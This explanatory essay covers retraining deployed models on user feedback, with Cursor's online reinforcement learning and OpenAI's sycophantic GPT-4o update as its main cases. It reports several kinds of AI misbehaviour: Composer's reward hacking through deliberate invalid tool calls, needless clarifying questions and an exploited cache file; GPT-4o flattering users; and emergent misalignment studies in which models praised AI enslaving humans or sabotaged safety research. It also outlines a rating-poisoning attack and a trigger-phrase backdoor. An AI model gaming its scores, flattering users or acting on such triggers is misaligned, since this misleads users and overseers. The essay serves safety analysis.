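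*Federated Agent Optimization* (2026) proposes that firms keep their records and complete work histories private and share more abstract lessons, including skills, notes and weights. It treats the choice of what to share as a trade-off between usefulness, leaked information and the amount of communication required. Karanam says his company sometimes avoids training on customers' data by generating artificial records that resemble them overall. But a model can learn from artificial records only what their generator captured, so they may lack the unusual cases that make real records valuable.

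A developer can also limit how far any one customer's records move the weights, and then add random noise. Differential privacy formalizes this. Suppose no customer may move a weight by more than 0.001. A thousand customers teaching the same lesson can still move it by 1, but one customer's effect is too small to distinguish from the noise. The model could learn to read a common invoice this way, but the wholesaler's freight rule would have to stay in the wholesaler's own notes or adapter.

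## What has happened when deployed models were retrained on use

The fullest public account of a company pooling its users' experience comes from Cursor, which makes a program for writing code with AI. The program can detect whether a user keeps, rewrites or deletes an edit. This gives the company feedback on much of the model's work without having to ask for it, whereas the wholesaler's bookkeeper gives feedback only when she notices a mistake.

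### Learning when to make a suggestion

Cursor started by retraining a small model called Tab, which predicts a programmer's next change and suggests it. Tab was handling over 400 million requests a day, and too many of its suggestions were wrong and distracting. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes how the company retrained the model using which suggestions people accepted and rejected.

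In a simplified version of their scoring, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the user would accept a suggestion with probability p, showing it earns on average

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is positive only when p is above 25%, so training teaches the model to show nothing when p is lower. The actual scoring also depends on the size of the suggestion.

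To find out which way to move the weights, the training program multiplies each score by the direction that would make that suggestion more likely, then averages:

direction of change = average of [score × ∇ log π(suggestion | code)]

The formula holds only for suggestions that the current weights produced, so after each update Cursor had to release the new version to users and collect reactions to its suggestions before it could update the model again. Each round took between an hour and a half and two hours.

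The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, users accepted about as many suggestions as before, and nearly all the improvement came from leaving out ones they would have rejected. Every copy of Tab now benefits from what the model learned from millions of people's work about when not to make a suggestion, though it did not necessarily learn to program better.

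### A new Composer every five hours

Composer is Cursor's larger model, an agent that edits files and runs commands. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe a similar cycle for it:

1. Cursor serves a checkpoint to users, and its software records how they respond.
2. Other software turns billions of tokens of these interactions into scores.
3. The training program uses the scores to adjust all the model's weights.
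4. Cursor runs the new checkpoint through a set of tests, including its own coding benchmark, CursorBench, to look for significant losses.
5. If the results are good, Cursor releases the checkpoint, and the cycle starts again.

The whole cycle takes about five hours, so users can get several new versions in a day. Cursor released them through Auto, a setting in which the company chooses the model.

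Composer still does most of its learning in simulated programming environments. Jackson and colleagues say that a computer is easy to simulate, but the person directing the work is not. Composer's research lead, Federico Cassano, said in Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that a model can also sometimes detect that an environment is fake, and that it then behaves differently than it would with a customer. Training on real use avoids both problems.

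Cursor ran an A/B test of the updated Composer 1.5, giving some users the new version and others the old one. The new version's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, its users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues don't give the starting rates or margins of error. If 10% of follow-ups had been dissatisfied, a 3.13% drop would bring that to about 9.7%. These gains are small, and an edit can also stay in the code because nobody has noticed a mistake in it.

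#### Why Cursor doesn't train only on real use

Cassano calls the live method "pretty inefficient". Each step needs a very large batch of interactions, and many of Cursor's chips sit idle while the interactions come in. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which runs much of the computing for Composer, adds that in simulation a model can try the same task 16 or 128 times. If it succeeds in 15 attempts out of 16, the results show that the task was easy and that the one failure was a real mistake. A customer's request produces only one attempt, so it is unclear whether a good result came from a good answer or an easy question.

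Failed attempts annoy customers in live use, while in simulation they only waste computing time. The model therefore has to be good before live training begins, or nobody will use it and provide feedback. Dzhulgakov calls live training the "cherry on top", and Cassano says it can improve a good model but can't create one from scratch.

Sharing the result is comparatively easy. Composer 2's weights take up about a terabyte, but Dzhulgakov says a step of reinforcement learning leaves so many of them unchanged that the difference might be 20 times smaller. Cursor's software usually sends this difference to computers on the other side of the world in under a minute. A twentieth of a terabyte is 400 billion bits, not far below the trillion that Hinton imagined copies exchanging. He was about right about how much information copies can share, but Cursor needs billions of tokens of use to work out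 what those bits should be.

### Two ways Composer cheated

Reward hacking means earning a high training score without doing what the score was meant to measure. It is also common in simulated training, but Jackson and colleagues say live training is riskier because the model can exploit any part of the system that collects and scores interactions. They describe two cases.

Composer calls tools to read files or run commands, and some of its calls were invalid. Cursor originally threw those examples away, so an invalid call never earned a bad score. Composer then learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail.

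Composer could have learned to make broken calls without any plan, although Jackson and colleagues write that it made them "deliberately". Suppose that on a hard task it makes a valid attempt 90% of the time and a broken call the other 10%. Most valid attempts fail, and each failure makes valid attempts less likely. Training ignores the broken calls, but the two probabilities must add up to 100%, so broken calls become more likely. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as failures.

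In the other case, part of Composer's score came from its edits, and it learned to put off risky ones by asking the user a clarifying question, because it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. Asking is often appropriate, but the scoring never gave Composer a reason to stop, and the share of responses that contained edits fell steeply. Cursor's engineers noticed this in their monitoring and changed the scoring. Tab also earns zero for doing nothing, but that works because the programmer can keep typing without a suggestion, whereas a coding agent has to edit code to be useful.

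Jackson and colleagues argue that live training also makes cheating harder to get away with. In simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, but real users want their work done and will react badly, which in effect alerts developers to each attempted hack.

That is convincing when the user can see the problem, as with an agent that keeps failing to run a command. It is less convincing for the clarifying questions, which Cursor found by tracking how often the model made edits. A version that avoided risky edits might have done well in the A/B test, since its remaining edits would be easier and users would be more likely to keep them. A developer therefore needs to watch some measures that aren't part of the score.

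### What Cursor did next

Composer is good evidence that a developer can train one set of weights on lessons from many users and repeat the process within hours. It isn't evidence that each copy can learn from a few corrections. Cursor trains centrally, on huge batches, in one field where feedback arrives quickly. Javed's objection still applies, since the same weights have to accommodate one firm's habits along with everyone else's. Jackson and colleagues say they are exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations.

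We also learn little about forgetting from this case. Cassano says that Cursor cares only about software engineering inside its own product and wants to free the weights from "distractions". Cursor might therefore not mind if Composer got worse at French while learning to code, though the developer of a general chatbot would.

The five-hour interval between updates is also for short tasks, where Composer's users mostly respond within an hour of an edit. As agents take on jobs that last many hours, they will get feedback less often, and Cassano expects the interval to grow again. Jackson and colleagues think the feedback will at least be clearer, because users will be judging finished work.

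Cursor's later announcements describe larger and less frequent releases. *Introducing Composer 2.5*, from May 2026, emphasises difficult software-generated practice tasks, 25 times as many as for Composer 2. It also describes a form of self-distillation that could make better use of feedback. When the model made a particular mistake during a long task, such as calling a tool that didn't exist, the training software inserted a hint there listing the available tools. It then trained the model to respond the same way without the hint. One wrong call among hundreds would hardly change an ordinary score for the whole task. The bookkeeper's remark about freight is this kind of hint, although Cursor used the method in its training runs and not to learn from individual customers.

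Composer 2.5 also found new ways to cheat. In some practice tasks, it had to rebuild a feature that Cursor had deleted from a program. In one, the model found a leftover cache file and used it to work out what the deleted function had looked like. Cursor caught this with monitoring agents.

In July, Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* described a general model, built with SpaceXAI, whose training included trillions of tokens of data from Cursor's users. In August, Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.6* described a model trained with more material that an earlier model had generated. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor the same month, and the product became Grok Build at the end of November, as Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*. None of the three model announcements mentions updates every few hours. Cursor may have continued them without saying so, but it describes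 slower pooling for the Grok models, in which months of use go into the next named version.

These releases allow a rough check of Patel's prediction that the company with the most use to learn from will pull ahead. On version 4.0 of CursorBench, Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* gives its newest model 46.3%, compared with 51.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 41.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. So Cursor doesn't lead even on its own test, despite having an enormous record of programmers at work. The check is weak, though, because Anthropic and OpenAI also have a great many programmers among their users. Cursor's clearer advantage has been price. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that Composer 2.5 came third on an independent index of coding agents at $0.44 a task, while the leader cost $4.14. That advantage probably comes more from specialising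 in one kind of work than from live updates.

According to *RL in Real Life*, by the investment firm Greylock, the maker of the Devin coding agent, Cognition, was another early user of live reinforcement learning and, like Cursor, used it to tune code suggestions based on whether people accepted them.

### How GPT-4o learned to flatter

An accepted edit is at least some evidence of good code, but a chatbot's users mostly judge how an answer strikes them. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a frank account of what happened when such judgements entered the training of an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT.

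OpenAI trained its updates by reinforcement learning on a combination of scores for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. For the April update, it added a score based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. These ratings are often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a better one. OpenAI believes that the new score and several other changes together weakened the main score's influence, which had been limiting flattery.

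A small example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 for quality and 0.5 for ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If only quality counts, the honest answer wins. If quality counts for 60% and ratings for 40%, then

honest: 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.68

flattering: 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.72

Training now favours flattery, even though quality still counts for more than ratings. The flattering answer wins as soon as ratings count for more than a third of the total, so a developer who raised the ratings' share gradually would see no change in which answer won until that point.

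The new GPT-4o flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and some of them were asking for deeply personal advice.

#### Why the tests missed it

OpenAI's automated tests of the update, which covered mathematics, coding, conversation and personality, had generally looked good. None of the tests it required before a release measured flattery. The company had also tested each change separately, and each had looked beneficial.

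It then gave the model to a small number of users in an A/B test, and they seemed to like it. But the test measured, among other things, thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A model trained on ratings would be expected to get high ones whether its answers had improved or it had learned to flatter.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who had spent time talking to the model, thought its behaviour felt slightly off. Some were worried about its tone, though none specifically reported flattery. OpenAI relied on the model's good numbers over the testers' impressions, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

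The company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it could see something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions in ChatGPT, which quickly reduced the harm. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It has since added tests for flattery to its release process and committed to blocking a release over bad behaviour even when the A/B test results look good.

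The GPT-4o update was an ordinary release that used user ratings as one ingredient, not a live update of the kind Cursor makes. OpenAI had released five major updates to the model in about a year. It presents its explanation of the episode as an early assessment, so nobody outside the company can say how much of the flattery came from the ratings. Still, the update did what pooling is supposed to do. It combined the reactions of a great many people, including their shared liking for being agreed with, in one set of weights that OpenAI then gave to everybody.

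The GPT-4o case also counters part of Cursor's argument that real users make cheating hard to hide. Jackson and colleagues write that if the score truly captures what users want, a higher score means a better model "by definition". GPT-4o's users did want agreeable answers, at least when they rated them.

### Safety tests for a model that keeps changing

Yejin Choi, a computer scientist, raised a more general objection at Davos in January 2026. Students of machine learning are taught to keep training and testing separate, and Choi said that mixing them is "almost a sin". A model that keeps learning after release breaks that rule. According to Transformer, she concluded that "all the safety tests that we did previously may not be valid anymore".

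This can happen because the weights have changed since the test, or because the model has trained on the test. In a mild example of the second, Grok 4.5's training data accidentally included an old copy of Cursor's own code, which gave the model an advantage on CursorBench. Cursor said it didn't know how large the advantage was. It removed the data for future models and began revising the benchmark. CursorBench was also one of the tests Cursor used to decide whether a new Composer was fit for release. A company that trains on everything its users do, and whose users include its own engineers, will find it hard to keep any realistic test out of the training data.

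#### Narrow training with broad effects

Research from 2025 suggests that it isn't safe to repeat only the tests related to what an update changed, such as testing only a model's coding after an update that taught it about code.

Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the model answered coding requests with insecure code and didn't mention the flaw. They then asked it questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of these questions, it gave disturbing answers, such as that AI should enslave humans, about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none. When the training requests asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a class on computer security, the effect disappeared, so the code alone didn't cause it. The training seems to have taught the model something about what sort of assistant it was.

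In another version of the experiment, the model wrote insecure code in training only when a particular phrase appeared in the request. Afterwards it gave disturbing answers only when the phrase was present, so tests without the phrase would not have revealed the problem.

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model information about ways to cheat, then trained it in real coding environments where those tricks worked. When the model learned to use them, it also began to behave badly in other ways, including trying to sabotage AI safety research. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting largely prevented the other bad behavior.

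Composer's two hacks were much milder, and Cursor reports no such side effects. Both studies were also designed to produce the problem, using data or information that no sensible developer would choose. But live training rewards whatever users accept, including code with security holes they haven't noticed. If a scoring fault lasts for dozens of updates, the damage may not show up on a coding benchmark.

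The damage may be easy to repair once someone discovers it. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found that a few hundred harmless examples were enough to restore good behaviour in models that had changed this way.

#### Users who want to change the model

Ordinary users can mislead training by accident, and others may try to do it on purpose. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hilel and colleagues (2025) showed how one person could do this using only prompts and rating buttons. The attacker asks the model to pick at random between a normal answer and a false one, then gives a thumbs-up when the false one appears. If the developer trains on those ratings, the model becomes more likely to give the false answer to other people, who never saw the attacker's prompt. In experiments, this method inserted made-up facts, fake financial news and insecure coding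 habits.

The researchers ran the training themselves, so the result doesn't show that the attack would work on a commercial product. Cursor's batches contain billions of tokens, so one person's ratings would have almost no effect on how the model answers a common question. But the attacker might be the only person who had rated an answer to an obscure question. Limiting how much any one customer can change the weights would help, unless the attacker opened many accounts.

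### How often to update, and how much to check

The best reply to these worries is that central updates can be tested before release and reversed afterwards. Cursor has one version of Composer to examine at a time and can return to the previous one, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. If every copy changed its own weights as it worked, testing one would not establish how the others behave. Bing Liu told Transformer that even a single model becomes "really hard to control" when several parts of it are learning at once, because nobody knows which part is making the mistakes.

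The reply is weaker when updates come quickly. Five hours is long enough to run automated tests but not for experts to spend days talking to a model, and at OpenAI only the expert testers sensed that something was off. Automated tests can also miss rare failures. If a model does something dangerous once in a million conversations, a test with 10,000 prompts has about a 1% chance of catching it.

More releases also mean more chances for a fault to get through. Suppose each update had a 1% chance of containing a serious fault that the tests missed. Five updates a year, as for GPT-4o, would carry about a 5% chance of at least one such fault. A five-hour cycle allows about 1,750 updates a year, so 17 or 18 of them would be faulty on average. A five-hour update changes the model much less than a major one, so its risk should be lower, but that risk would need to be about 350 times lower to keep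 the yearly total the same.

Frequent retraining also makes it harder to roll back a model. OpenAI started restoring the old GPT-4o about four days after it began the release. In four days, Cursor's cycle could produce 19 new versions, each trained on people's reactions to the one before. A developer that discovered a fault on the fourth day would have to identify the last good checkpoint and discard the data collected since. Rolling back would not undo effects outside the model, such as a decision somebody had already made on bad advice.

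Slower updates also have drawbacks, because known mistakes stay in the product for longer and the training data gets out of date. Jackson and colleagues say that training on responses from an older version makes the model more likely to overdo a behaviour until it no longer helps. Quick cycles also limit how far a model can change before someone looks at the results, and Cursor found and fixed both of its hacks.

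A developer could give frequent updates to a small share of users and release them to everyone only after a week or a month of thorough testing. It could compare each version with one from several months earlier, to catch losses too small to show up in a single update. It could also restrict frequent updates to an adapter, which is easy to remove.

How often it is reasonable to retrain a model depends on how much harm a mistake does and how soon somebody notices it. A programmer can undo a bad edit in seconds, and Cursor will usually know about it within the hour. A wrong freight code could sit in the wholesaler's books until an audit, and by then a five-hour retraining cycle would have updated the model hundreds of times.
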